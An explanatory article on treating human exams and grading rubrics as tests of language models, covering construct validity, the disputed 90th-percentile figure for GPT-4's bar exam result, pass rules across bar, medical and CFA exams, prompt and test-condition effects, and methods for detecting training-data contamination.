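# Human exams and grading rubrics as tests of what AI models can do

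## Exams, rubrics and what a score is evidence for

Human exams are tests designed to assess people, such as the bar exam for lawyers, medical licensing papers, finance certificates, and marked essays at school and university. Since late 2022, researchers, companies and journalists have also given them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and have cited the marks as evidence of what those programs can do. A mark is a count of points, and reading it as evidence of an ability requires further assumptions. Educational testing has a body of theory, about seventy years old, for identifying and checking those assumptions. Test specialists call the ability a test is meant to measure, such as legal reasoning, the *construct*. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of that ability.

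### Why AI developers took to exams

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 led to a series of reported exam results. *What is the right way of assessing AI?*, a post by the assessment company No More Marking, lists exams that ChatGPT had apparently passed, including legal, medical, business-school and sommelier exams. The company had also found that ChatGPT wrote better than tens of thousands of eight-year-olds. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, included a table of exam marks when it announced its GPT-4 model in March 2023.

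Exams were attractive largely for practical reasons. An exam comes with written questions, an answer key, a pass mark set outside the AI industry, and thousands of human results to compare with the model's. Newspaper readers also know roughly what the bar exam is, while most know less about any research benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models). Researchers used exam questions in their benchmarks too. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from the leading conferences and found that 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing material.

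As of 2026, leading models score near the top on many of these exams. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) states that they exceed average human accuracy on many benchmarks, and that AI researchers mostly report such results as if the score and the capability were the same thing.

### What a licensing exam is for

Michael Kane, then director of research at the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which coordinates the US bar exam, explained the exam's purpose in *The Role of Licensure Tests* (The Bar Examiner, 2005). A licence protects the public from practitioners who lack basic competence. It does not guarantee excellent service, and examiners do not mean it to rank lawyers by quality. The exam is only one of several requirements. Candidates normally also need a degree, and they must pass a check on character and fitness.

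Kane considers two more direct ways of judging readiness and finds both impractical. Examiners could watch candidates at real work, but people's performance varies a good deal between tasks, even similar-looking ones, so a fair judgment would need a large and expensive sample. The US National Board of Medical Examiners spent three years trying to build a reliable bedside assessment of medical students. When two observers rated the same student, each with a different patient, their agreement was no better than chance. Examiners could also check whether scores predict later performance. However, nobody has a good measure of the quality of a lawyer's service, and people who fail never practise, so the most important comparison, between those who pass and those who fail, can't be made.

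The remaining option is to test a limited set of competencies. Examiners choose those that a written paper can measure consistently and whose absence would put clients at risk. A trial may last months, but a candidate answers an exam question about it in a minute, by choosing among four courses of action for the defence attorney.

The exam tests a small part of what a candidate knows, and examiners infer the rest. This works fairly well with people because human abilities tend to occur together. Somebody who can solve 200 short legal problems in six hours has almost always spent years reading cases, and can usually also do things the exam doesn't test directly, such as follow a client's story, remember it the next week and notice when a document is missing. The same abilities may not occur together in a language model, a possibility the exam's designers had no reason to consider.

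Even for people, a low exam mark is decent evidence that a candidate is not ready to practise, but a high mark is weaker evidence of readiness. Kane calls the tested competencies "necessary, but not sufficient" for effective practice. Knowing contract law does not make anyone a good negotiator, but a lawyer who does not know it endangers clients. A headline saying that a model has passed the bar therefore reports the weaker kind of evidence.

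### Items, pass marks and percentiles

An *item* is one exam question, with its answer options if it has any. *Item facility* is the share of test-takers who answer it correctly, so if 55 of 100 candidates get it right, the facility is 0.55. *Item Analysis for Educational Achievement Tests (Exams)*, like many textbooks, calls this figure "item difficulty", which is confusing because a higher value means an easier item. Facility matters in judging a model because two models with the same total score may have missed quite different questions. One may have missed the items that people tend to miss, while the other missed items that nearly every candidate gets right.

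The *pass mark*, often called a cut score in the US, is the score an examining body requires its human candidates to reach to pass. The Uniform Bar Examination, which many US jurisdictions share, is scored on a 400-point scale, with 50% of the weight on a multiple-choice paper, 30% on essays and 20% on two practical writing tasks (The Bar Examiner, *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)*). Each jurisdiction sets its own pass mark. Idaho lowered its mark from 280 to 272 with the February 2017 exam, so a candidate with 275 points would have failed there in 2016 but passed a year later (The Bar Examiner, *Minimum Passing UBE Score, by Jurisdiction*). Kane acknowledges that the pass mark rests on a judgment about how good is good enough. Expert panels can inform that judgment, but no measurement can determine the pass mark.

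A *percentile rank* is the percentage of scores in a *comparison group* that fall below a given score, so it means little unless the reader knows who was in the group. NCBE (2026), the National Conference of Bar Examiners, reported that 44,472 people took the multiple-choice bar exam in July 2026, with a mean scaled score of 140.7, down from 142.4 in July 2025. A score of 141 was therefore below the mean in 2025 and just above it in 2026. The mean fell because the group of test takers had changed. Differences in difficulty between sittings don't explain the drop, because the examiners adjust scores for them through a procedure called *equating*, which The Bar Examiner's *Testing Basics* describes.

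### Rubrics

Essays need a *rubric*, a set of written rules for awarding marks. In *holistic* scoring the grader judges the whole answer and places it in one overall band. In *analytic* scoring the grader marks each criterion separately and adds up the results. Suppose a seller offers a van by email and promises to keep the offer open until Friday, sells it to somebody else on Wednesday without telling the first buyer, and receives that buyer's acceptance on Thursday. An analytic rubric for the question "Is there a contract with the first buyer?" might read:

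- Issue (0–2 marks): identifies that the answer turns on whether the seller withdrew the offer before the buyer accepted.
- Rule (0–3 marks): states that a withdrawal takes effect only once the buyer learns of it.
- Application (0–5 marks): applies the rule to the dates and concludes that Thursday's acceptance made a contract.

An answer that identifies the issue and reaches the right conclusion, but never states the rule, might earn 2, 0 and 3 marks, or half the total. A holistic grader using a six-band scale could put the same answer in band 4, "sound but thin". The analytic marks show where the points came from, while the holistic band leaves room for merits that no line of the rubric covers, and also for an impression of polish. Under both systems, graders practise on sample answers until their marks agree, which examiners call *calibration*.

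### Reliability and validity

The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines *reliability* as the consistency of scores over repeated applications of a measurement procedure. Marks are reliable if the same candidate would get much the same mark from a different grader or on another version of the exam. For an individual, reliability is usually expressed as the *standard error of measurement*, the typical spread of the scores that one person would earn on repeated equivalent exams. People who publish model scores often omit any such figure. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

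Agreement between graders does not guarantee *validity*. Two graders who marked essays by counting the words would agree perfectly, but their marks would be almost no evidence of legal reasoning.

Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), located validity in the meaning that people give to test scores and in what they do as a result, rather than in the test itself. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, give the medical example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen. The test is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because it often gives a high reading when no cancer is present, which leads to needless biopsies. It is still useful for following patients after treatment. Because the same test can be a good basis for one decision and a poor one for another,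 calling an exam "validated" is not very informative unless the intended use is also given.

A rival to Messick's account holds that a test is valid if the ability it is meant to measure causes the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat the two accounts as complementary, which seems right for present purposes. The causal account specifies what one hopes is true, that legal reasoning produced the answers, and Messick's focuses on the evidence for a particular claim.

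### Four inferences and two threats

Kane turned this view of validity into a working method, described at length in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013). Anyone using a score first writes down the claim and every assumption behind it, then looks for evidence, starting with the assumptions most likely to fail. The assumptions fall under four inferences. *Scoring* goes from the answer to the mark, *generalisation* from the mark to the whole subject, *extrapolation* from the subject to practice, and *decision* from practice to some action. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who adapt the scheme to machine-learning benchmarks, write the underlying logic as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M and assumptions A together yield an inference I. They also borrow Kane's picture of a bridge with several spans, which has to close if any one of them fails.

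Messick named the two main ways an interpretation of a score can go wrong. *Construct underrepresentation* means that the test leaves out part of the ability being tested. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that something other than that ability affects the scores. It can lower marks, as when a history paper in difficult prose penalises weak readers, or raise them, as when a clue in the wording gives the answer away or a musician in a sight-reading test already knows the piece. Messick held that every assessment has both problems to some degree.

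What counts as irrelevant is open to argument. Messick's example is skill in explaining mathematics, which an examiner might call a distraction in a test of mathematical knowledge but essential to a broader "mathematical power". Clear prose in a legal essay raises the same difficulty, because it is part of being a good lawyer but not part of knowing the law. An examiner has to decide in advance which of these the marks should reflect.

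### One result, followed through

Suppose a developer gives a new model a bar-style exam. The model answers 160 of the 200 multiple-choice questions correctly, and its essays earn a passing mark. The developer announces that the model reasons about law as well as a newly qualified lawyer. A law firm reads the announcement and considers letting the model write routine letters to clients without review.

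The scoring inference holds only if the answer key is right and the person or program reading the replies records the option the model actually chose. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 21.1% of the benchmarks required answers in a set format. Such formats can themselves be hard for models, so a score may partly measure how well the model followed the format. Essay graders must also apply the rubric as they would to a human candidate and give points for the law in the answer. If they reward confident, polished writing beyond what its content deserves, the total contains irrelevant variance before anyone interprets it.

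To generalise from the score is to treat the 80% as an estimate of how the model would do across all the questions the examiners might have set. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are jointly sufficient for this: the questions are independent of the model, they are independent draws from the same population, and there are enough of them. The number of questions is the easiest to check. If the 200 questions were a random sample, the standard error would be the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 200, or about 2.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 74% to 86%. Independence from the model is harder to check. It fails if the developer trained the model on the questions or close copies of them, which is known as *contamination*, and having more questions does not correct for this.

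A sample can also be skewed in ways that never mattered for people. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how it handles large numbers.

Scores can change on new questions even when researchers try carefully to draw them in the same way as the old ones. Researchers led by Recht rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, by following the original recipe, and image-recognition models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures. The philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the models' ranking hardly changed, and conclude that the ranking on ImageNet deserves more trust than the absolute scores. If the same is true of exams, the claim that this year's model beats last year's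 is safer than the claim that it knows 80% of the law.

Extrapolation is the step from exam performance to performance at work. Even if the model would get about 80% on any bar paper, the developer's claim about newly qualified lawyers holds only if the model also has the skills that the exam omits, or if those skills don't matter. The main danger here is underrepresentation. Writing letters to clients depends on finding out the facts, noticing what the client has left out and knowing when to ask a colleague. For human candidates, the degree and the character check cover some of these skills, but the model has sat only the exam. The natural evidence would be its performance on real files, which is scarce in AI research generally. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues examined used complete real-world tasks. In one post, No More Marking says it would prefer to give a model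 a probationary period in the job, as employers do with new staff, and calls exam success "essentially meaningless" until somebody knows how the model achieved it. That goes too far, since a bad result on a fresh paper would have told the firm something useful.

The firm's decision also depends on things that no exam measures. Freiesleben and Zezulka require a decision rule to reflect the real gains and losses, to be fair across groups and to have no harmful effects on the wider system. For the firm this means asking how much harm a wrong letter would do, who would catch it, whether the mistakes fall mainly on particular clients, and what happens if a hundred other firms use the same model and send out the same mistake. The firm can't answer these questions from the bar's pass mark, because the examiners set it for admitting human beginners who had also met the other requirements. When the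 evidence falls short, Freiesleben and Zezulka's procedure is to narrow the claim and test it again. The exam result alone could perhaps justify a trial in which the model drafts letters and a lawyer reads every one before it goes out.

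## Choosing the paper, the conditions and the human comparison group

A total such as 160 correct answers out of 200 depends on decisions the tester makes before the model receives the first question. The tester chooses the exam paper, drops any questions the model cannot take, writes the instructions, switches web search on or off, and decides how many times to run the test. To report the total as a pass or a percentile, the tester must also choose a pass rule or a group of people for comparison. GPT-4's 2023 bar exam result, the best-known case, drops from about the 90th percentile to the 45th when only the comparison group changes.

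### The paper and its missing questions

People who test models can choose between past papers, official practice papers and mock exams sold by preparation companies. A past paper comes with real candidates' results, but its questions may have been online for years and could have been in a model's training data. The questions in a new commercial mock are less likely to have been, but the mock may be easier or harder than the real exam. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers more than thirty exams and contests, using both recent official papers and practice exams from study books that the company bought.

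Pictures are a common reason for altering a paper. When OpenAI gave multiple-choice questions to a version of GPT-4 without image input, it replaced each picture with the word "IMAGE" and a meaningless file name. That version scored 157 (62nd percentile) on the quantitative part of the GRE, a US test for graduate admissions, and the version with image input scored 163 (80th percentile). For questions with written answers, OpenAI described the diagrams in words for both versions, so a person did some of the interpreting that a candidate has to do alone.

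Other researchers drop questions and then have to decide how to apply the pass rule to the rest. Korea's medical licensing exam requires at least 40% in each session and 60% overall. *KorMedMCQA-V* (2026) applies those percentages to the questions that remained after exclusions, 281 from the 2022 exam and 307 from 2023. One session has only 20 questions, so each answer there is worth five percentage points. Of 32 general-purpose models with downloadable weights, 9 passed on the 2022 questions and 12 on the 2023 questions, so at least three passed in one year and failed in the other.

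### Prompts, tools and repeated runs

Human candidates all read the same printed instructions, but a tester can try many wordings on a model. Keeping the best result from several attempts at the same questions inflates the score. In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the headline figure in an earlier paper by some of them, 50.3% for GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice section, came from the best combination of prompt and settings. The averages in that earlier paper were between 42% and 46%. For most of its multiple-choice exams, OpenAI guarded against this inflation by adjusting its method on one exam paper and then running another once for the reported score.

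Researchers call a prompt *zero-shot* if it has no worked examples and *few-shot* if it has some. *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide* (Kasagga, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 studies, 40 of them zero-shot. OpenAI's multiple-choice prompts included sample questions with model explanations, so its percentages come from different conditions than those in the medical literature.

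Whether web search should be on depends on the claim. It should be off if the score is meant to reflect what the model knows, since human candidates sit these exams without books. It could reasonably be on if the question is how well a professional would do with the product. Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026), in *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, tested four models on Japan's medical licensing exam through the ordinary chat pages and turned search off. Grok-4 had no switch for it, so they instructed it not to search, which gives less assurance.

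Test conditions can also lower a model's score. Liu and colleagues counted 117 wrong answers across the four models. In 31 of them, the model chose several options, including the correct one, on a question that allowed only one. They attribute these errors to the models losing track of the instructions. However, the exam prints the one-answer rule at the start of each section, and the researchers opened a new chat for most questions without adding a prompt of their own, so the models may never have received the rule.

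A model can answer the same question differently each time, partly because of *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. Repeating the exam shows how much the score varies. OpenAI ran the written questions only once because human marking was slow. It also used a version of GPT-4 from 1 March 2023 for most multiple-choice questions and an unfinished version from 23 February for the written ones, so some of its exam totals combine marks from two slightly different models.

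### How GPT-4 took the bar exam

In OpenAI's table, GPT-4 scores 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam ("~90th" percentile) and GPT-3.5 scores 213 ("~10th"). OpenAI relied on collaborators at Casetext, a legal AI company, and CodeX, a legal informatics centre at Stanford University, to run this exam, and Katz and colleagues describe their method.

The 200 multiple-choice questions came from a purchased official practice exam, which NCBE had compiled from past questions to resemble a full paper. The written part used six essay questions and two practical tasks from the July 2022 exam. In each practical task, a candidate drafts a legal memo from a supplied file of facts and law. OpenAI checked all of this material for overlap with GPT-4's training data and found none.

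On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 had to respond as if it were taking the bar exam and rank its top three answers. Under one version of the prompt, it also had to give a justification and a legal authority. GPT-4 took the paper 18 times, with three runs for each combination of two prompts and three temperature settings. It averaged 75.7% correct, against about 68% for human candidates, and its results by subject ranged from 61.1% in civil procedure to 88.1% in contracts.

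The written half differed more from what a candidate faces. A candidate has 30 minutes for an essay question and sees its three or four parts together. The researchers found that GPT-4 gave more detailed answers when it received one part at a time, so they submitted the parts separately and lightly reworded each as a complete sentence. For the practical tasks, they moved the instructions to the end of the prompt and again included only one part. Splitting the questions removed some of the planning a candidate has to do, such as dividing time and space between the parts.

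Two of the authors, a tenured law professor and a lawyer licensed in several jurisdictions, marked the answers together. They compared them with "good" answers that state bars publish, debated each mark and tried to be conservative. They also showed a selection to other lawyers, who marked it as high or higher. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on the essays and 4.2 on the practical tasks. The total was:

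157 (multiple choice) + 84 (essays) + 56 (practical tasks) = 297

OpenAI's figure is one point higher because the 2023 draft gave a multiple-choice score of 158. The written scores match a simple proportion of the available points, since 4.2/6 of the 120 points for essays is 84 and 4.2/6 of the 80 points for practical tasks is 56. Bar examiners instead scale written marks to the multiple-choice scores, so that both halves have about the same mean and spread.

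GPT-4's total was above the pass mark in every state that used the exam, since pass marks ranged from 260 to 273. It would still have reached the most common pass mark, 270, if its written answers had been marked considerably more harshly. It had 157 points from multiple choice, so it needed 113 from the written half, which by the same simple proportion is an average of about 3.4 out of 6.

### From 297 points to the 90th percentile

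The percentile was much less well supported. NCBE does not publish percentiles for the Uniform Bar Exam, and states usually publish only pass rates. OpenAI cites score distributions for its other exams but gives no source for this one. In the 2023 draft by Katz and colleagues, the figure appears in a footnote that refers to a percentile chart from a recent sitting. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the chart was for the Illinois bar exam of February 2019. Illinois published such charts until it adopted the uniform exam that July, and its old exam was similar enough for people to use the charts as a rough guide to percentiles on the uniform exam.

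The month of the bar exam skews the comparison, because most people who sit it in February are retaking it after failing in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, there were 426 repeaters and 284 first-time candidates. Repeaters score lower, which shows in the Illinois charts. The median was about 264 in February and 282 in July, and a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile in February but the 70th in July.

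The figure changed as universities repeated it. Illinois Tech, the lead author's university, announced in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* that GPT-4 had scored "75 percent on the bar exam" and that this placed it in the 90th percentile. The 75% covered only the multiple-choice questions, while the percentile was for the whole exam. Bucerius Law School, another of the lead author's affiliations, published nearly the same text with "top 15%" instead. More than three years later, *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) still cites a bar result near the 90th percentile.

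### Martínez's recalculation

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, kept the score of 298 and changed the people. For all July candidates he used the Illinois chart for that month. No chart exists for first-time candidates, so he modelled their scores as a normal distribution. NCBE puts their mean multiple-choice score at 143.8. Because examiners scale the written half to match, Martínez doubled this to get a mean, μ, of 287.6 for the whole exam. The standard deviation σ then follows from a pass rate:

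σ = (x − μ) / z

Here x is the pass mark, and z is the point on a standard normal curve where the share of people below it equals the exam's failure rate. Martínez used New York's pass mark and pass rate, and his percentiles imply a σ of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, above the mean, which corresponds to the 62nd percentile.

To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, he removed everyone who scored below 270. About 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, and 62% score below GPT-4's 298. GPT-4 therefore outscored about 45% of those who passed, calculated as (62 − 31) / (100 − 31).

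| Comparison group | Whole exam | Written half |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates (Illinois chart) | about 90th | 69th |
| All July candidates (Illinois chart) | 68th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 15th |

The article's abstract gives the whole-exam percentile in the last row as the 48th, but its results section gives the 45th, which matches the calculation. In the article's conversion table, the 48th percentile corresponds to a score of 300.

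All of these are estimates. The charts describe the exam Illinois used before the uniform one, and the last two rows are based on an assumed normal distribution. The 15th percentile is also based on the assumption that everybody who scored below 135 on the written half failed the exam. Martínez concedes that this is implausible, because strong multiple-choice results can make up for weak essays.

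He also doubts the essay marks. Official graders work from a detailed point sheet, receive training and first mark 30 sample essays blind until they agree. The two authors did none of this, and nobody knows what marks the "good" answers had received. GPT-4's results on other writing tests were much lower: about the 54th percentile on GRE writing and between the 8th and 22nd on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, a US high-school test. OpenAI hired outside graders with relevant experience for those exams. If the bar essays deserved nine points fewer, GPT-4's score on the written half would drop from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates.

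The multiple-choice score held up better. Martínez repeated that section 50 times and got an average of 75.6%, almost exactly the original figure. Changing the temperature made no significant difference, but changing the prompt did. GPT-4 got 70.9% right with a bare request to answer the question and 79.5% with detailed instructions and worked examples. Among first-time candidates, those scores correspond to the 64th and 87th percentiles, so reporting a percentile without the prompt can mislead readers almost as much as reporting it without the comparison group.

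Katz and Bommarito told Reuters in May 2023 that they stood by the 90th percentile and considered it conservative. They said they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and compared it with candidates from before the pandemic, which anecdotal evidence suggested had set law students back. Neither point addresses the objection about February. On the Illinois chart for July, the 90th percentile is at 320 points, 22 more than GPT-4 had. By the simple proportion above, its written answers would have needed an average of about 4.9 out of 6, instead of 4.2, to reach that score. Both sides agree that the lack of official score distributions makes any conversion uncertain. They also agree that GPT-4 passed, and Martínez accepts that the essay marks would have to be wildly wrong to overturn that result.

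### Three levels of finance exams

A later paper, *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, December 2025), avoided the dispute over percentiles by reporting only percentages and passes. It tested nine models on 980 mock questions covering the three exam levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) programme, a qualification for investment professionals. Six were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and all six passed every level.

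| Level | Mock papers | Pass rule | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Three official papers, 540 multiple-choice questions | 70% overall and 60% in every topic | 97.6% (Gemini 3.0 Pro) |
| II | Two official papers, 176 multiple-choice questions | 60% overall and 50% in every topic | 94.3% (GPT-5) |
| III | Three commercial papers, 132 multiple-choice and 132 written questions | 63% as the average of the two parts | 86.4% on multiple choice (Gemini 2.5 Pro); 92.0% on written answers (Gemini 3.0 Pro) |

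The 92.0% is for the written half of Level III only. With the same prompt, Gemini 3.0 Pro got 80.3% on the multiple-choice half, so its average for the level was about 86%. The researchers used only an OpenAI model, o4-mini, to mark the written answers, giving it a reference answer and the mock provider's rubric. They describe its marks as an approximation that qualified analysts still need to check, partly because such graders tend to favour long answers.

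The pass rules also came from outside the CFA Institute. Patel and colleagues took those for Levels I and II from an earlier study of language models and the one for Level III from an estimate on an exam-preparation website. The choice of pass rule hardly matters for the top models, which score far above any likely pass mark, but it matters more for models near the line. At Level II, GPT-4 got 55.7% when it had to answer directly and 69.9% when asked to reason step by step, so the prompt decided whether it passed.

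Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each got about 86% at Level II with the step-by-step prompt, but answered only 13 of the 24 ethics questions correctly. That is 54%, just above the topic minimum of 50%. The 24 questions come from two exam papers, though, and a candidate has to pass on one. If the ethics questions were split evenly, each model met the minimum on both papers only if it got six right on one and seven on the other. The reactor-operator study used a stricter method, scoring fourteen past exams separately, each against the official threshold and without rounding up.

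Patel and colleagues conclude that these models already have more expertise than a junior or mid-ranking analyst needs. But no analysts took the papers, and the test covered only exam questions. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that by late 2025 several models could comfortably pass realistic mock versions of all three levels.

### Why a pass mark can mean something else for a model

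Researchers often reduce a pass rule to one percentage. Kasagga and colleagues compared 16 models with a single threshold of 60%, although their data came from ten national exam systems, and reported that 13 models exceeded it. Japan requires at least 160 points in the sections on essential knowledge and a separate pass in the other sections, where the mark in 2025 was 221 out of 300, or about 74%. A model that scored 65% would therefore pass under the 60% threshold but fail in Japan. Japanese candidates also fail, whatever their score, if they pick more than three "taboo" options, which are answers that the examiners prohibit.

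Official pass marks also change, as Idaho's did for the bar exam. *JMed48k* (2026), which covers eleven Japanese health professions, shows the physicians' pass threshold rising by seven percentage points between 2021 and 2024, while the laboratory technologists' threshold stayed at 60%.

Even when the correct rule is applied, the result may be less informative about a model than about a person. The Uniform Bar Exam generally has no minimum score for any one section, so points from one can offset weakness in another. This matters little for human candidates, because people who are strong in one section are usually strong in the others. Compared with people who passed, however, GPT-4 was at the 69th percentile on multiple choice and the 15th on written work. Its total was comfortably above the pass mark, but anyone who judged its legal writing by that total would have overrated the writing.

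People also take the exam under limits that barely affect a model. They work from memory and have an average of one minute and 48 seconds for each multiple-choice question. Martínez argues that GPT-4 in effect took an open-book exam because it had stored so much text during training. That seems too strong, since a model can recall its training text incorrectly, but time pressure and fatigue do lower human scores for reasons unrelated to legal knowledge.

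Bar candidates gain almost nothing from points above the pass mark, so a model's percentile among those who passed also partly reflects how much they chose to study. Alexander (2024), in *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, quotes Martínez comparing those candidates to recruits who must run a mile in seven minutes and so may not train to run it faster. The comparison between models and people is fairer on an exam where rank has consequences, such as Spain's exam for specialty training. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) applies that exam's scoring and allocation rules, using published data linking scores to ranks.

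### Results on a newly sat medical paper

Liu and colleagues' Japanese study avoids several of these problems. In August 2025, they gave the 2019 and 2025 exam papers to four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1, Grok-4 and GPT-5. The health ministry had released the 2025 questions and answers on 28 April that year, after all four models' stated training cutoffs. The researchers gave the models the pictures as well as the text, asked each question once and applied the official scoring rules.

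All 400 questions on the 2025 paper counted toward the score, and the models got 384 to 386 of them right (96.0% to 96.5%). Their results on the 2019 paper were not significantly different. All four models passed both papers, and none chose a taboo option. On the non-essential sections they scored about 290 out of 300, while students averaged about 230 in 2025. The student average comes from a preparation school because the government does not publish one, but a modest error in it would not explain a gap of about 60 points.

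Across the two papers combined, accuracy was 97.1% to 97.6% on text-only questions and 91.1% to 96.1% on questions with pictures. A study that left out the pictures would have missed this weakness, including the models' tendency to confuse left and right on X-rays and CT scans.

The models have since improved, and the pass mark now does little to distinguish them. *From Small to Large* (November 2026) tested fourteen models on four medical question sets. On questions in the style of the US licensing exam, every model scored above 60%, which counts as a human pass, and the human expert figure is 87%. The paper finds the claim of expert-level performance firm for that set, marginal for a set about research abstracts, and false for MedMCQA, a set from Indian medical entrance exams on which the expert figure is 90%. The fourth set, MedBullets, has no published human figure. Anyone reporting "expert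 level" therefore needs to name the exam, just as they need to name the comparison group when reporting a percentile.

### What an exam claim should report

Someone who wants to judge or repeat an exam result needs these facts:

- the exact model version, the date of the test, and whether different versions answered different parts;
- the name, year and source of the paper, and whether it was a real, official practice or commercial mock exam;
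- every question that the testers removed, reworded or split, and how they handled pictures;
- the full prompt, including any worked examples, and how the testers chose it;
- which tools the model had, and how the testers switched off the others;
- the number of runs, the average and the spread, with any "best run" figure labelled as such;
- who or what marked the written answers, with which rubric, and whether the markers knew that a model had written them;
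- the score on each section as well as the total;
- the official pass rule for that year, with any minimums for topics or sessions, or a plain statement that the rule is an estimate;
- for a percentile, the date of the sitting, who took it, and where the score distribution came from.

An early version of GPT-4 scored about 297 out of 400 on a Uniform Bar Exam made up of an official multiple-choice practice paper and the written questions from July 2022. It answered the written questions one part at a time, and two of the study's authors marked its answers without an official rubric. The total was above the pass mark in every state that used the exam. An estimate that assumes normally distributed scores puts the total at roughly the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates and the written half at about the 42nd.

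## Checking whether the model has seen the questions

If a model read an exam's questions during training, its score on that exam is a poor guide to its results on others. Testers can check for this contamination in several ways, but all of them miss some kinds of leak, and most don't show how many marks a leak added.

### How questions and answers get in

The simplest way for a model to see test questions is through verbatim copies, since developers collect training data from public websites that include exam papers and benchmark files. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, describe less direct routes. Paraphrases, translations, teaching materials and worked solutions can preserve a problem while changing its wording, and some developers may include test questions on purpose to get a higher ranking. Exam-preparation books may also contain reworked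 versions of old questions with the answers explained.

A model can also pick up test questions through *distillation*, in which a developer trains it on another model's output. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that questions can spread this way even when the developer has excluded known benchmarks. They also cite audits with widely varying results. One flagged over 16% of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects including law and medicine, for Meta's Llama 2. Another flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks for GPT-3.

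Some training on exam material is legitimate, just as it is for human candidates to work through past papers. Training becomes damaging when it includes the test questions themselves or close copies. OpenAI, for example, mixed practice questions from two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM-8K, into GPT-4's training data. It checked that the GSM-8K test questions were not among them and advised readers to treat the GSM-8K score as falling between that of a model new to the test and that of a model fully trained for it.

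### Answers leaked during the test: the MIT curriculum paper

Testers themselves can also leak the answers. In June 2023, Zhang, Florin and colleagues reported in *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* that GPT-4 had achieved a perfect score on questions from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's degrees in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. They had collected 4,550 questions from 30 courses and drew 288 at random from those with a written solution and no images. They kept the collection private so that developers could not train future models on it.

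The leak came from the testing procedure. The models first answered each question without examples, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 0 to 5 against the official solution. If an answer didn't get full marks, the model tried the question again with the three most similar questions in the collection, and their solutions, added to the prompt. The remaining questions went through further rounds, with step-by-step reasoning and then self-criticism, until GPT-4 had given full marks to everything.

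Retrying in this way uses the answer key to decide when to stop. Someone guessing at random on a four-option question has a 76% chance of getting it right within five independent guesses (1 − 0.75⁵). The worked examples were a second leak, because the question most similar to a test question may be another part of the same problem or a near copy.

Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, became suspicious within an hour of starting to examine the paper. They compared GPT-4 to a student "fed the answers to a test right before taking it". According to Wccftech's *No, ChatGPT 4 Can't Get an MIT Degree* (2023), they also found 10 unsolvable questions. Full marks on an unsolvable question mean that either the prompt contained the answer or the grading was wrong, so including a few such questions in any exam helps detect both problems.

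The students then began regrading the answers that GPT-4 gave without being shown examples. In their provisional results for the first 96, about 58% were correct, 32% were incorrect, and the rest were invalid or mostly correct. Three of the paper's MIT co-authors said in a statement that a colleague had posted it without the consent of many of the others, and that GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree. The paper was withdrawn.

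GPT-4 could still answer many such questions. *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* (2024) reports that systems like GPT-4 correctly answered up to 85% of assessment questions at EPFL, a Swiss technical university. MIT's AI committee has since reported signs that AI is upending problem sets and take-home exams.

### Searching the training text

A developer can search the training data for the exam questions. For GPT-4, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols from the questions and the training data, picked three random 50-character strings from each question, and flagged the question if any of them appeared in the training data. It then recalculated the exam score without the flagged questions.

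The share of questions flagged was 0% for the bar exam, 39% for the LSAT (the US law-school admission test) and 73% for Advanced Placement US history. When the flagged questions were removed, the estimated LSAT score of the version without image input rose from 161 to 167. On world history, the grade fell from 5, the highest possible, to 4. OpenAI found that the changes were generally small and that scores rose about as often as they fell, and concluded that contamination had not substantially affected its results.

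That conclusion depends on the flagged and unflagged questions being equally hard. GPT-4 got 64% of the flagged LSAT multiple-choice questions right and 84% of the others. Having read a question is unlikely to make a model worse at it, so the flagged questions were probably harder. On another exam, a similar difference in difficulty could hide a benefit from leaked questions.

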